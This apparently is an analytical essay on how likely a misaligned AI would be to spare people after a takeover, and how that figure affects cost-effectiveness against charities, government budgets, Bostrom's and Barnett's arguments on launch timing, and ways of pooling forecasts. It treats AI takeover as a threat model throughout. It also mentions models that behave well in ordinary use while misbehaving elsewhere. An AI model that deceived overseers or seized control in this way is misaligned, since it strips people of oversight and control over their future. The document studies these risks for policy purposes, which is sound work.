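US agencies use the value of a statistical life to decide whether a safety rule is worthwhile. They base this value on what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently uses this figure. Even if the AI has a 90 percent chance of sparing people, AI safety in this example prevents each expected death for less than a thousandth of that amount.

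If the US government counted only Americans, who make up about 4 percent of the world's population, the cost per American life saved would be about $34,000 with a sparing probability of 10 percent and $303,000 with one of 90 percent. The threshold is still 47 times the higher figure. The cost would exceed the threshold only if the sparing probability were above about 99.8 percent.

Charities that work in poor countries are much harder for AI safety to beat. The charity evaluator GiveWell (2021), in estimates last updated in November 2025, put the cost of saving a life at $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for malaria medicine, $4,500 for encouraging infant vaccination and $5,500 for malaria nets. In the example, AI safety saves lives at a lower cost than all four if the sparing probability is 50 percent, but at a higher cost than all four if it is 90 percent. It becomes more expensive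 than vitamin A supplements at about 65 percent and more expensive than malaria nets at about 78 percent.

These crossing points depend heavily on the invented price. The next table varies it and uses $4,500 as the charities' cost per life.

| Cost of cutting p by 0.1 points | Cost per life, s = 10% | Cost per life, s = 90% | When AI safety is cheaper than the charities |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $140 | $1,200 | throughout the range |
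| $10 billion | $1,400 | $12,200 | if s is below about 73% |
| $100 billion | $13,600 | $122,000 | nowhere in the range |

Raising the chance of being spared from 10 to 90 percent changes the choice between AI safety and the charities only if reducing the chance of takeover by 0.1 percentage points costs between about $3.7 billion and $33 billion.

The choice also depends on the size of the budget. GiveWell directed $427 million to its recommended programmes in its 2025 financial year and expects that money to save about 86,000 lives. It thought the total might reach $1 billion in 2026. A $10 billion budget would be 23 times the 2025 amount. GiveWell funds the best opportunities first and expects the cost per life to rise, perhaps quickly if its funding grows fast. If the average cost rose to $10,000, AI safety in the example would save lives more cheaply up to a sparing probability of about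 88 percent. Someone giving $1,000 can still save lives at roughly today's cost, so a small donor and a government could agree about the AI and still reasonably choose differently.

The charities have two advantages that the cost per life leaves out. They mostly save young children, who have more years ahead of them than the average victim of a takeover would. Their effects are also easier to measure. Although GiveWell calls its estimates highly uncertain, researchers can count how many children die with and without malaria nets, while nobody can count the takeovers that a safety project prevented.

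### When a ninefold difference changes the choice

Raising the chance of being spared from 10 to 90 percent cuts expected deaths from a takeover by a factor of nine. This can change whether AI safety ranks above another option only if their costs per life saved are within a factor of nine of each other. If AI safety saves a life for $1,400 when the chance of being spared is 10 percent, it saves one for $12,600 at 90 percent. An option that costs between $1,400 and $12,600 per life saved becomes the better choice at some point as the chance rises. An option that costs $500 is better than AI safety across the whole range, and one that costs $1 million is worse.

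If someone has narrowed their range of sparing probabilities, two projects must be closer in value before the choice between them is in doubt. Greenblatt compared 25 percent expected deaths with 90 percent, a factor of 3.6. If experiments and arguments leave someone with a sparing probability between 40 and 60 percent, expected deaths vary by a factor of only 1.5. Most estimates of a good project's effect on takeover probability are far less precise than that, so Greenblatt's advice is sound for people whose views are already close to his, but less sound for someone who might come to believe in 90 percent survival.

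The chance of being spared doesn't change which of two projects to prevent takeover saves more lives, because each saves lives in proportion to how much it lowers the probability of takeover. The exception is when the projects prevent different kinds of takeover, some deadlier than others.

The sparing probability matters a great deal, however, when preventing takeover competes with preventing another catastrophe for the same money. Suppose that a pandemic would kill 5 billion people and that lowering its probability costs as much per percentage point as lowering the probability of takeover. A 0.1-point cut in the pandemic risk saves 5 million expected lives. The same cut in takeover risk saves more only if the sparing probability is below 39 percent. People who differ on that probability alone could therefore rank the two risks differently.

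### What a government would pay for living citizens

Shulman and Thornley applied ordinary cost-benefit analysis to a package of US measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and they assume a world population under 9 billion.

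Each American's risk of death then falls by at least 0.1 × 5/9, or about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million Americans, that saves at least 181,500 lives. Shulman and Thornley value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, which gives $1.27 trillion. They assume that the government pays at the start and the benefits arrive after ten years, and they discount at 7 percent a year, which leaves $646 billion. About 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so the benefit to them alone is about $517 billion, still more than the cost.

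They chose these numbers to be unfavorable to their own argument. They think a 0.5-point reduction in risk is a better estimate, which makes the benefits more than five times the cost. If they also value each life at $11.8 million and use a 3 percent discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

The 5/9 is the minimum share of people killed in a catastrophe, which follows from the paper's definition of a catastrophe as at least 5 billion deaths. When someone asked why the threshold was so high when other writers use 1 billion deaths or a tenth of humanity, the reply was that the benefits might not exceed the costs with a lower one. On the paper's most cautious numbers, lowering the threshold to 1 billion deaths while keeping the same 0.1-point reduction in risk cuts the guaranteed benefit from $646 billion to about $129 billion, well under the cost.

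If every catastrophe that the package prevented were an AI takeover, the benefits to living Americans would cover the cost on the cautious numbers only if the chance of the AI sparing people were below about 57 percent. On the numbers Shulman and Thornley consider more reasonable, those benefits would still be nearly three times the cost at a 90 percent chance.

Most of the $400 billion is for preventing pandemics, however, and whether an AI would spare people doesn't affect how many a pandemic would kill. They think AI safety and governance might cost up to $10 billion of the total. In the example above, the same amount lowered the takeover probability by 0.1 percentage points. If the AI work supplied only a tenth of the package's cautious 0.1-point reduction, saving a life would cost $13,600 at a 10 percent chance of being spared and $122,000 at a 90 percent chance, and global health charities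 would be the better choice throughout that range. Even at 90 percent, saving an American life would cost about $3 million, well under the government's figure of $14.2 million.

### Whether to spend and how much to spend

A government that has decided to fund AI safety must also decide how much to spend. Shulman and Thornley expect steeply diminishing returns from spending on catastrophes, partly because the best projects are funded first and partly because each project makes the others less useful. In their example, two measures against engineered pathogens would each halve a 1 percent risk. The first removes half a percentage point, and the second removes only a quarter of a point.

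Because spending has diminishing returns, the best budget changes less with lethality than the cost per life saved does. Suppose the first $10 billion cuts the takeover probability by 0.1 percentage points, and each further $10 billion cuts it by half as much as the one before. A US government that valued American lives at $14.2 million each would spend $60 billion if the sparing probability were 90 percent and $90 billion if it were 10 percent, so a ninefold increase in lethality would raise the budget by half.

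*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) treats the problem more fully. Jones, a Stanford economist, models a selfish person who divides income between consumption and reducing a one-off risk of extinction that arrives in ten years. In the main case the risk is 1 percent. Spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter. The person values the rest of their life at about 180 years of consumption, which corresponds to $10 million for an average American.

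Jones found that this person should spend 15.8 percent of GDP on safety every year for the decade. The share is 8.3 percent if the risk is half as large and 23.2 percent if twice as large. If the risk is 0.1 percent, the person should spend nothing, because even the first dollar is worth more spent on consumption than on safety.

For a selfish person, the relevant risk is p × f, the chance of dying in a takeover. The table's values come from solving Jones's equation with this risk and his other assumptions.

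| Takeover probability (p) | Best share of GDP, s = 90% | Best share of GDP, s = 50% | Best share of GDP, s = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 8% | 15% |
| 2% | 0% | 16% | 22% |
| 10% | 16% | 33% | 38% |

The chance of being spared matters most to people who doubt that a takeover will happen. For someone who thinks a takeover is 10 percent likely, Christiano is largely right. Lowering the chance of being spared from 90 to 10 percent raises the best budget about 2.4-fold, and every figure in that row is far larger than what governments spend now. For someone who thinks a takeover is only 1 or 2 percent likely, the same change raises the best budget from nothing to more than a tenth of the economy.

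The exact percentages are not very reliable because nobody knows how well money reduces this risk. Jones ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen values, including extinction risks from zero to 2 percent. On average, the best amount to spend was 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, mainly those that combined a low risk with ineffective spending. In an interview with Stanford GSB (2026), he said that nobody needs to believe the probability is 90 percent before acting, because even 1 percent justifies economically large measures. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reaches a similar answer with a planner who looks ahead indefinitely. It finds that it is worth paying at least 10 percent of consumption every year, even on estimates of doom as low as 1 percent.

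Jones values a life at $10 million, which is the most people would pay for safety per life saved, not what safety costs. One reader of his paper objected that charities save lives for about $5,000 each, some 2,000 times less. If AI safety can also save lives for a few thousand dollars each, it is about as cost-effective as the charities, and if it costs more, a rich country may still find it worth buying for its own citizens.

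### Preventing a takeover or making one less deadly

Safety work can reduce expected deaths by making a takeover less likely or less deadly. Training an AI to care about people could do both. Redwood Research notes that some measures might reduce deaths from failed takeover attempts even if those measures didn't stop AI from eventually taking over.

In the exchange between Christiano and Dai, one commenter thought that a 50 percent chance of death would motivate people more than a 90 percent chance, because they could do more to improve their odds. At 90 percent, extinction would have so many possible causes that removing one would change little. This argument is reasonable for making takeovers less deadly, but not for preventing them, because each prevented takeover saves more people when lethality is high.

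A simple calculation can compare two projects, assuming a 10 percent probability of takeover and an AI that would spare either everyone or no one. The first project cuts the odds of a takeover by a third, which lowers its probability from 10 to about 6.9 percent. The second cuts by a third the odds that the AI would kill everyone if it took over.

| Sparing probability (s) | Lives saved by making takeover less likely | Lives saved by making killing less likely |
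|---|---|---|
| 10% | 229 million | 35 million |
| 50% | 127 million | 82 million |
| 90% | 25 million | 25 million |

If the chance of takeover is 10 percent, preventing it saves far more expected lives than making the AI less likely to kill when the AI would probably kill everyone, but has no advantage when the chance of being spared is 90 percent. If the chance of takeover is 30 percent and the chance of being spared is still 90 percent, making the AI less likely to kill saves more expected lives, 76 million compared with 64 million. However, people would still be under the AI's control after a takeover, which counts against this approach for anyone who, like Christiano, minds losing control as well as dying.

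## When the alternative is delay and death from old age

One way to prevent a takeover is to build superintelligence later, or never, but some people alive today would then die before better medicine arrived. Bostrom calculates how much risk is worth accepting to avoid that wait. The highest risk his calculations support is already high, and the possibility that a misaligned AI would spare people seems to raise it. Wei Dai worried in 2023 that readers would reason this way.

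### Surgery instead of Russian roulette

People who want to halt AI development sometimes compare it to Russian roulette, but Bostrom prefers to compare it to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die of severe heart disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and an aligned superintelligence, one that did what people wanted, might cure diseases and reverse ageing.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. Without it, he assumes, the average living person has 40 years left. With it, everyone would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. At that constant rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy as long as

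(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below 97.1 percent.

Bostrom told a reader that he had picked the 1,400-year figure somewhat arbitrarily, to illustrate that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is quite high. IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* reports that he still used it on a podcast in November 2026, giving a range of 1,200 to 1,400 years and calling that range perhaps "a quite conservative lower bound". Neither the podcast nor the paper offers clinical evidence that people could live that long.

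If the gain is smaller, much less risk is worth taking. In another of Bostrom's cases, superintelligence only raises people's remaining years from 40 to 60, and the highest risk worth taking is 33.3 percent. That rises to 66.7 percent if life after the launch is twice as good as life now, and to 93.3 percent if it is ten times as good.

### When a takeover might not kill everyone

These limits apply to the risk of death, not the risk of takeover. Bostrom cites Christiano and Greenblatt, among others, for the claim that a misaligned AI might not kill everyone. He notes that the highest tolerable chance of *misaligned* superintelligence could therefore be above 97 percent, plausibly even 100 percent.

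Whether 100 percent is right depends on how long the survivors would live. Let p be the chance that launching superintelligence leads to a takeover, s the sparing probability, and L the average number of years that survivors live afterwards. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − p) × 1,400 + p × s × L > 40

When a takeover is certain, p is 1 and the condition simplifies to s × L > 40. If survivors get the full 1,400 years, a probability of being spared above about 3 percent is enough. If the AI spared only one person in ten, people would live an average of 140 more years. But if survivors live only the 40 years they could have expected anyway, a certain takeover can't raise life expectancy, even if the AI spares everyone.

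The table gives the highest takeover probability at which launching still raises life expectancy, for both of Bostrom's cases.

| Sparing probability (s) | Aligned AI gives 1,400 years; survivors of a takeover get 1,400 | Aligned AI gives 1,400 years; survivors get 40 | Aligned AI gives 60 years; survivors get 60 | Aligned AI gives 60 years; survivors get 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97.1% | 97.1% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
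| 10% | no limit | 97.4% | 37.0% | 35.7% |
| 50% | no limit | 98.6% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| 90% | no limit | 99.7% | no limit | 83.3% |

So Bostrom's 100 percent requires a misaligned AI that spares people and also extends their lives. Survivors would have to live more than 80 years on average if the AI had a 50 percent chance of sparing people, and more than 400 years if the chance were 10 percent.

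When an aligned AI would give people 1,400 years, the probability that a takeover spares people rarely affects the choice between launching now and never launching. Even if every takeover kills everyone, launching is better when the probability of takeover is below 97 percent, and almost everyone's estimate is lower than that. The sparing probability matters more when an aligned AI would give people only 60 years. In that case, someone who thinks a takeover is 35 percent likely should refuse to launch if every takeover kills everyone, but should accept if half of people would survive, even if the survivors lived only an ordinary lifetime.

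### How long to wait

Few people have to choose between now and never. A patient can also wait for a better surgeon, and Bostrom's next model looks for the best time to launch. It assumes that people die at a constant rate m₀ of 1/40 a year before the launch and m₁ of 1/1,400 a year after a successful one. The risk that the launch kills everyone starts at p₀ and falls by a fraction g each year as safety research advances. With r = −ln(1 − g), a person's expected remaining years if the launch happens at time t are

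E(t) = 40 × (1 − e^(−m₀t)) + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) × 1,400

The first part is the time people live before the launch. The second is the chance of still being alive for it, times the chance of surviving it, times 1,400 years. The best delay is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less.

Including the sparing probability, s, only requires adjusting p₀. If survivors of a takeover get the full 1,400 years, p₀ becomes p₀ × (1 − s), since only the people who die lose anything. If survivors get 40 years, p₀ becomes p₀ × (1 − s × 40/1,400), which is almost the same as p₀. The next table assumes that a launch today would have a 50 percent chance of ending in a takeover and that safety research removes 5 percent of the remaining risk each year.

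| Sparing probability (s) | Best delay if survivors live 1,400 years | Best delay if survivors live 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.8 years | 8.8 years |
| 10% | 6.7 years | 8.7 years |
| 30% | 1.8 years | 8.6 years |
| 50% | none | 8.5 years |
| 90% | none | 8.3 years |

Each year of waiting removes 5 percent of the remaining risk, but 2.5 percent of people die during that year. At these rates, waiting is no longer worthwhile once the risk of dying at the launch has fallen to 32 percent. If half of people would survive a takeover and then live 1,400 years, that risk is already 25 percent today, so there is no reason to wait. The best delay falls to zero when the probability of being spared reaches about 36 percent.

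That zero depends on an unrealistic death rate of 2.5 percent a year, which would mean 205 million deaths annually. The actual number is 62 million, or 170,000 a day. The average living person may well have 40 years left, but most of the deaths will come decades from now, so a short delay loses far fewer lives than in the model. With the actual death rate of about 0.76 percent, waiting remains worthwhile until the risk of dying at the launch falls to about 12 percent. Launching at once is then best only if the probability that the AI would spare people is above 77 percent. At 50 percent, the best delay is about 15 years instead of none, or somewhat less because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age.

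The pace of safety research, which nobody knows, matters as much. Bostrom finds that both very slow and very fast progress favour an early launch. Starting from a 50 percent risk of universal death, the best delay is zero if research removes 1 percent of the risk each year, because waiting achieves too little. The best delay is 9.4 years if research removes 10 percent a year, but only 1.7 years if it removes 90 percent, because most of the risk is soon gone.

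The model also gives a year of life in the distant future the same weight as next year. Many people don't think that way, so Bostrom tries discounting future years by 3 percent a year. Forty more years are then worth more than half as much as 1,400, instead of one thirty-fifth. The highest risk of universal death worth accepting, compared with never launching, falls from 97 to 44 percent. In the example with 5 percent yearly progress, the best delay grows from 8.8 years to 15.3 if nobody would survive a takeover, but it is 8.9 years if half would survive for an ordinary lifetime. The prospect of an ordinary life after a takeover is therefore a much stronger reason to launch sooner for someone who discounts the future than for someone who doesn't.

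Bostrom's more detailed models separate the time before anyone can build the system from a deliberate pause afterwards. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, because researchers can then study it directly and use it in their work. In one scenario, they reduce the risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first few months, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for the next five years, and 2 percent from then on. The best pause is 3.6 months if the initial risk of death is 5 percent, and 1.3 years if it is 20 or 50 percent.

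If a takeover is 50 percent likely and survivors would enjoy all the benefits of an aligned AI, the best pause is 1.3 years for any chance of the AI sparing people between zero and 60 percent. Even at 90 percent, a pause of a few months is best, so doubt about whether the AI would spare people is a poor reason to skip a pause at that stage. Bostrom summarizes his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that a badly run pause could backfire, for instance by moving the work to less careful countries or into the military, and says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

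### What life after a takeover would be like

An AI that spared people would not necessarily give them 1,400 good years. In the best case, they would live in comfort and good health in the kind of small utopia that Dai described, but would have no say in how the world was run. Anyone who cares only about surviving should then prefer a guaranteed takeover to a world without superintelligence, even if the AI would kill nine people in ten.

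An AI would need more goodwill to reverse human ageing than to spare people's lives. It could leave people alone because it had a weak aversion to killing them, but not cure their diseases. It might also stop them from developing the medicine themselves, since people with advanced biotechnology could be a threat. Survivors would then live about as long as people do now, and the case for hurrying to build AI would be almost as weak as if they had all died.

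Bare survival in shelters on a ruined Earth would be worse still. If the average person had 40 years left and life in a shelter were half as good as life today, those years would be worth 20 ordinary ones, so a takeover would halve the value of their remaining life even if it killed nobody.

Some survivors could have lives worse than death. A reader of Bostrom's paper argued that it leaves out this possibility, and that large numbers of people could end up in inescapable servitude if alignment nearly succeeded. Another replied that slavery has no economic purpose once machines do everything better than people. The first reader answered that powerful people also want to feel dominant. They were mostly discussing human rulers with obedient AI, which is not a takeover in Redwood Research's sense. But a misaligned AI could also want to use people in ways they would hate.

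A long lifespan makes such outcomes much worse, because medicine that could keep people healthy for 1,400 years could also keep them suffering for that long. Suppose a takeover is certain and the AI spares half of humanity, who then live for 1,400 years. If the bad lives are as bad as the good ones are good, launching is better than never launching if fewer than about 47 percent of survivors have bad lives. If the bad lives are ten times as bad, that threshold falls to about 9 percent. Nobody has good evidence for any of these numbers, but anyone who argues for launching on the basis of 1,400-year lives has to consider that some of those lives might be bad.

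The benefits of an aligned AI are uncertain too. One commenter asked why everyone would get the new medicine when rich people or powerful countries might keep it for themselves. If the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires were the only people to live for 1,400 years, humanity's average remaining life would rise by a little over four hours, which would justify hardly any risk.

### Whether people would agree to the gamble

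In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects that Bostrom has replaced what people want with a calculation of how long they would live. He thinks that if ordinary people were asked what risk of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, most wouldn't even say 1 percent and would find the question absurd. An advocate of speed could reply that these people misunderstand their own interests, but Haggstrom considers that unacceptable paternalism when the stakes are this high.

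Haggstrom offers no survey to support his guess, but Bostrom accepts part of it. Bostrom notes that few people would take a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. To allow for this, he makes each extra year worth less than the one before in one of his models, and the best delays get somewhat longer. He rejects the claim that life beyond seventy or so adds little, and thinks people who say this have in mind the illness and loneliness that often come with old age now. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most a month of their remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

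Haggstrom also wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Requiring everyone to agree would amount to a ban, which he thinks may be too strict. When another critic raised a similar objection, Bostrom answered that a patient usually makes the final decision about surgery, but someone can still analyse the risks to help them choose. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't entitle any AI company to act on the result. A majority could reasonably refuse even a takeover they expected to survive, because they would lose all control over their future.

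Another reader responded to Bostrom's footnote that treats the risk as an expected fraction of people killed. In the simplest model, a 97 percent chance that everyone dies is no worse than killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the other 3 percent can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second option monstrous. The reader added that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the first is worse, since it would probably leave nobody to rebuild.

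Bostrom replied that he hadn't called a 97 percent risk acceptable. He said the model shows only that life expectancy is higher with AI than with delay if the risk is below that level, and that it leaves out much that matters. Killing people at random, he added, may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the results are the same. He also said that some people object to a deal in which a few live for centuries and the rest die, because the outcomes are so unequal.

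Those replies work less well once the AI might spare some people. A takeover that kills 90 percent of people and gives the rest 1,400 more years of life has the unequal outcome that Bostrom says some people would mind. It would kill about 7.4 billion people yet raise the average remaining life from 40 years to 140, and few people would accept that average as the only test of a launch. Developers who knew this would happen and launched anyway could hardly say that they had merely allowed progress to continue.

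Concern for family also complicates the choice. Grandparents might want to wait for a safer launch because their grandchildren have long lives ahead of them, while younger people might want to hurry for their parents' sake. Bostrom thinks these wishes roughly cancel out across the population.

Delay affects people of different ages so differently that its gains and losses don't cancel out within every family. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that the model assumes after a successful launch, so waiting a year for a safer launch doesn't reduce their life expectancy. If research removes 5 percent of the risk a year, someone with a 10 percent chance of dying this year should prefer an immediate launch unless their risk of dying in it is above about two thirds. Parents in good health who care mainly about their children have good reason to wait, even if they give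 no weight to anyone not yet born.

Even a little concern for later generations changes the best time to launch. One commenter reran the model with an initial 20 percent risk that a launch would kill everyone, and assumed that safety research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year. For people who care only about themselves, the best delay is eight months. If they would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations, they would wait 11 years and still expect to live for about 1,000 years.

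### Barnett's case for speed

Barnett reaches a conclusion similar to Bostrom's without assuming that people would live for 1,400 years. He would wait one year if that cut the risk of human extinction by ten percentage points. He would not wait a decade to cut it by one point, because nearly a billion people would die in that time from diseases and ageing that AI might have cured.

The billion is somewhat high, since 170,000 deaths a day add up to about 620 million in ten years, but his judgment about both trades holds up well. Each year of delay loses about 62 million people, if superintelligence would have saved all of them. Cutting the takeover probability by one percentage point saves 82 million lives times lethality. To save more lives than it loses, a year's delay must therefore cut the takeover probability by at least:

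- 0.8 percentage points if the sparing probability is 10 percent
- 1.5 points if it is 50 percent
- 7.6 points if it is 90 percent

Delaying a year to cut the probability of takeover by ten percentage points is worthwhile at all three probabilities that the AI would spare people, and delaying a decade to cut it by one point isn't worthwhile at any of them. A delay that cut it by two or three points a year would be worthwhile if the chance of being spared were 50 percent, but not if it were 90 percent. These thresholds are probably too high, because new medicines would take time to reach everyone and superintelligence wouldn't prevent every death.

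The case for delay therefore depends largely on how much it would reduce the risk, and Barnett thinks the reduction would be very small. Aircraft, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely, found out what went wrong and fixed it. He expects AI to improve in the same way and thinks a pause would mostly interrupt that learning. He says that current models already follow their users' wishes and safety rules better than earlier ones did.

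This is a serious argument against pausing early, and Bostrom's expectation that research will go fastest once the system exists supports part of it. But engineers could learn from plane crashes because they could redesign the plane afterwards. After a successful takeover, nobody could correct the AI, even if everyone was still alive. Also, in January 2026 Barnett saw no empirical basis for thinking that models' good behaviour was an elaborate deception. The break-in at Hugging Face six months later doesn't establish that it was, but it shows that models can behave well in ordinary use and still seriously misbehave elsewhere.

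Improving medicine without superintelligence would also make waiting less deadly. Bostrom gives the example of treatments that would cut age-related decline by 90 percent within five years. People could then wait 50 years for a safer launch with less risk of dying first than they now face in ten years. A critic complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such treatments are, although they are the most obvious alternative to a risky launch.

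Barnett doubts that specialised medical AI would be enough. A commenter suggested speeding up biological tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, while slowing general-purpose AI. Barnett replied that medical progress depends on the whole economy. More medical research in 1925 would not have led to widespread MRI scanners, because hospitals also needed an industry that could produce liquid helium at scale. He thinks the AI systems most able to speed up such progress are the ones people fear. If he is right, slowing dangerous AI will also slow most medical progress. Otherwise, people alive today could have much of the benefit without betting on how a misaligned AI would treat them.

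## How to act when informed people disagree about the figure

People who are confident that the AI would spare humans give estimates of a takeover's death toll that are far below the published ones, and a government or donor has to act before the two sides agree.

### Checking that the disagreement is real

Suppose Clara and David agree on what would happen after a takeover. The AI would kill 20 percent of people within ten years. Pollution would cause another 30 percent to die early over the following decades, and the AI would freeze the brains of a further 15 percent so that it could revive them later. Clara counts only the first ten years and doesn't count freezing as death, so she puts lethality at 20 percent. David sets no time limit and counts freezing, so he puts it at 65 percent. Averaging their figures gives 42.5 percent, which isn't the lethality under either definition.

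Before combining estimates, it is therefore worth asking each person what they count as a takeover, what they count as death and which years they mean. Disagreement over whether to count takeovers that kill no one matters least because, as with Levin's figures, it doesn't change the overall share of people killed.

The time limit can matter a great deal. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, the sceptics' median for a catastrophe by 2100 ended at 0.12 percent and the concerned group's at 20 percent. But 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe in the next 1,000 years, so the groups may disagree partly about when a catastrophe would happen. On the present-generation view, a limit of about a century covers nearly everyone's remaining life, unless new medicine greatly extends lifespans.

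### Two ways to combine lethality estimates

Pooling means combining several people's probabilities into one. If three people define lethality the same way and estimate it at 1, 50 and 90 percent, the plain average is 47 percent.

Another method uses odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The three people's odds are 1/99, 1 and 9. Their geometric mean is the cube root of their product:

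(1/99 × 1 × 9)^(1/3) ≈ 0.45

Odds of 0.45 equal a probability of 0.45/1.45, or about 31 percent. Forecasters also call this method averaging the log-odds, because it gives the same answer as averaging the logarithms of the odds.

The confident low figure pulls the geometric mean of the odds down because each tenfold fall in the odds lowers that mean by the same factor, however small the odds already are. Greater confidence barely changes the plain average of the probabilities, because 1 percent is already close to zero. The table shows how the results change as the first person becomes more confident of survival. Expected deaths are calculated using a 10 percent chance of takeover.

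| Three estimates of lethality | Plain average | Geometric mean of odds | Expected deaths, plain average | Expected deaths, geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 50%, 90% | 50% | 50% | 410 million | 410 million |
| 1%, 50%, 90% | 47% | 31% | 385 million | 254 million |
| 0.1%, 50%, 90% | 47% | 17% | 383 million | 141 million |
| 0.01%, 50%, 90% | 47% | 9% | 383 million | 72 million |

A confident high estimate can pull the geometric mean of the odds above the plain average. Estimates of 10, 50 and 99 percent have a plain average of 53 percent, while the geometric mean of their odds gives a probability of 69 percent.

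If everyone agrees on the takeover probability, using the plain average of their lethalities gives the same result as averaging their expected deaths, because expected deaths are proportional to lethality. At a takeover probability of 10 percent, the people in the second row expect 8.2 million, 410 million and 738 million deaths, which average to 385 million. Someone who thinks one of the three is right, but has no idea which, should expect 385 million deaths.

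### What forecasting research supports

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, worked out when different methods give the correct probability. Averaging is correct when the figures describe alternative cases and only one applies, as when a question about "Cambridge" could mean the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. The geometric mean of the odds is correct if, for example, two sources with separate evidence both report log-odds twice as large as that evidence justifies. If each source instead reports independent evidence accurately, and all started from the same prior probability, the correct method is to multiply the odds without taking a root. Starting from 50 percent, the estimates of 1, 50 and 90 percent would combine to 8 percent.

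Disagreement about lethality looks most like a set of alternative cases, because people who estimate 1 percent and people who estimate 90 percent have mostly read the same arguments but disagree about what sort of mind AI training would produce. This description is imperfect, since someone who estimates 50 percent may already have given weight to both views.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* points out another problem with the geometric mean of odds. Suppose three experts consider whether a takeover would kill nobody, some people or everyone. Each gives 50 percent to a different outcome and 25 percent to each of the others. The geometric mean gives every outcome 32.5 percent, so the total is about 97 percent even though one of the three must happen. A commenter suggested scaling the figures up so that they total 100 percent. The post's author replied that the answer for one outcome would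 then depend on whether anyone had asked about the others.

One argument for the geometric mean is that a very low probability can reflect real knowledge. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that the geometric mean gives experts' low probabilities real influence, which the plain average doesn't. One commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* simulated experts who each looked at developing evidence at a random time. Averaging log-odds did better than plain averaging because the more extreme forecasts tended to come from experts who had looked later and knew more. The commenter said averaging log-odds also consistently did better on yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus.

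The plain average also has a weakness, because one very high estimate can dominate it. If nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth person puts it at one in ten, the average is about one in 100, which would make a cheap ticket look like a bargain.

In newer tests, no method of combining forecasts is clearly best. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, combined forecasts from 1,121 pairs of language models and checked whether each pair matched or beat the strongest single model in its group. Plain averages did so for 6.2 percent of pairs and geometric means for 4.6 percent. Weights learned from past accuracy raised the plain average's rate to 28 percent. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which combined repeated forecasts, also found that averaging log-odds was not consistently better.

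Nobody can learn such weights for AI takeovers, because there are no past takeovers to score forecasts against. A forecaster at 1 percent on Metaculus often knows something the others don't, but a 1 percent estimate for takeover could just as easily come from trusting one argument too much. The plain average is therefore the better default for estimating deaths, provided that none of the estimates is careless.

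The choice of method often does not change the decision. In the earlier example, $10 billion lowered the takeover probability by 0.1 percentage points. Saving a life this way would cost about $2,600 at a lethality of 47 percent and $3,900 at 31 percent. Both are less than the $4,500 that good global health charities need to save a life.

But the figure could determine whether delaying superintelligence is worthwhile. Suppose a year's delay cuts the chance of takeover by two percentage points but lets 62 million people die whom superintelligence would have saved. At 47 percent lethality, the delay is worthwhile because it prevents 77 million expected deaths. At 31 percent, it prevents only 51 million, fewer than the 62 million who die because of the delay.

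### When people also disagree about takeover

The same people often disagree about both the chance of takeover and its lethality. Suppose one person puts these at 50 percent and 90 percent, and another puts them at 5 percent and 10 percent. The first thinks each living person has a 45 percent chance of dying from a takeover, and the second thinks the chance is 0.5 percent. The average is 22.8 percent, or about 1.9 billion expected deaths.

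Averaging the takeover probabilities and lethalities separately and then multiplying the averages underestimates expected deaths. It again ignores the covariance, since the person who expects a takeover also expects it to be deadly. The result is 27.5 percent times 50 percent, or 13.8 percent, which is 740 million fewer deaths than multiplying each person's two estimates first and then averaging the products.

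If the two people swapped their lethality estimates, multiplying the separate averages would still give 13.8 percent, but their individual estimates of the chance of death would be 5 and 4.5 percent, which average to less than 5. So when people disagree on both quantities, each person should multiply their own figures before anyone pools the results.

The pooled lethality that goes with the pooled takeover probability of 27.5 percent is 83 percent, not 50. A takeover would be evidence that the first person was right, because that person thought it ten times as likely as the other did.

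### Whether to move towards someone who disagrees

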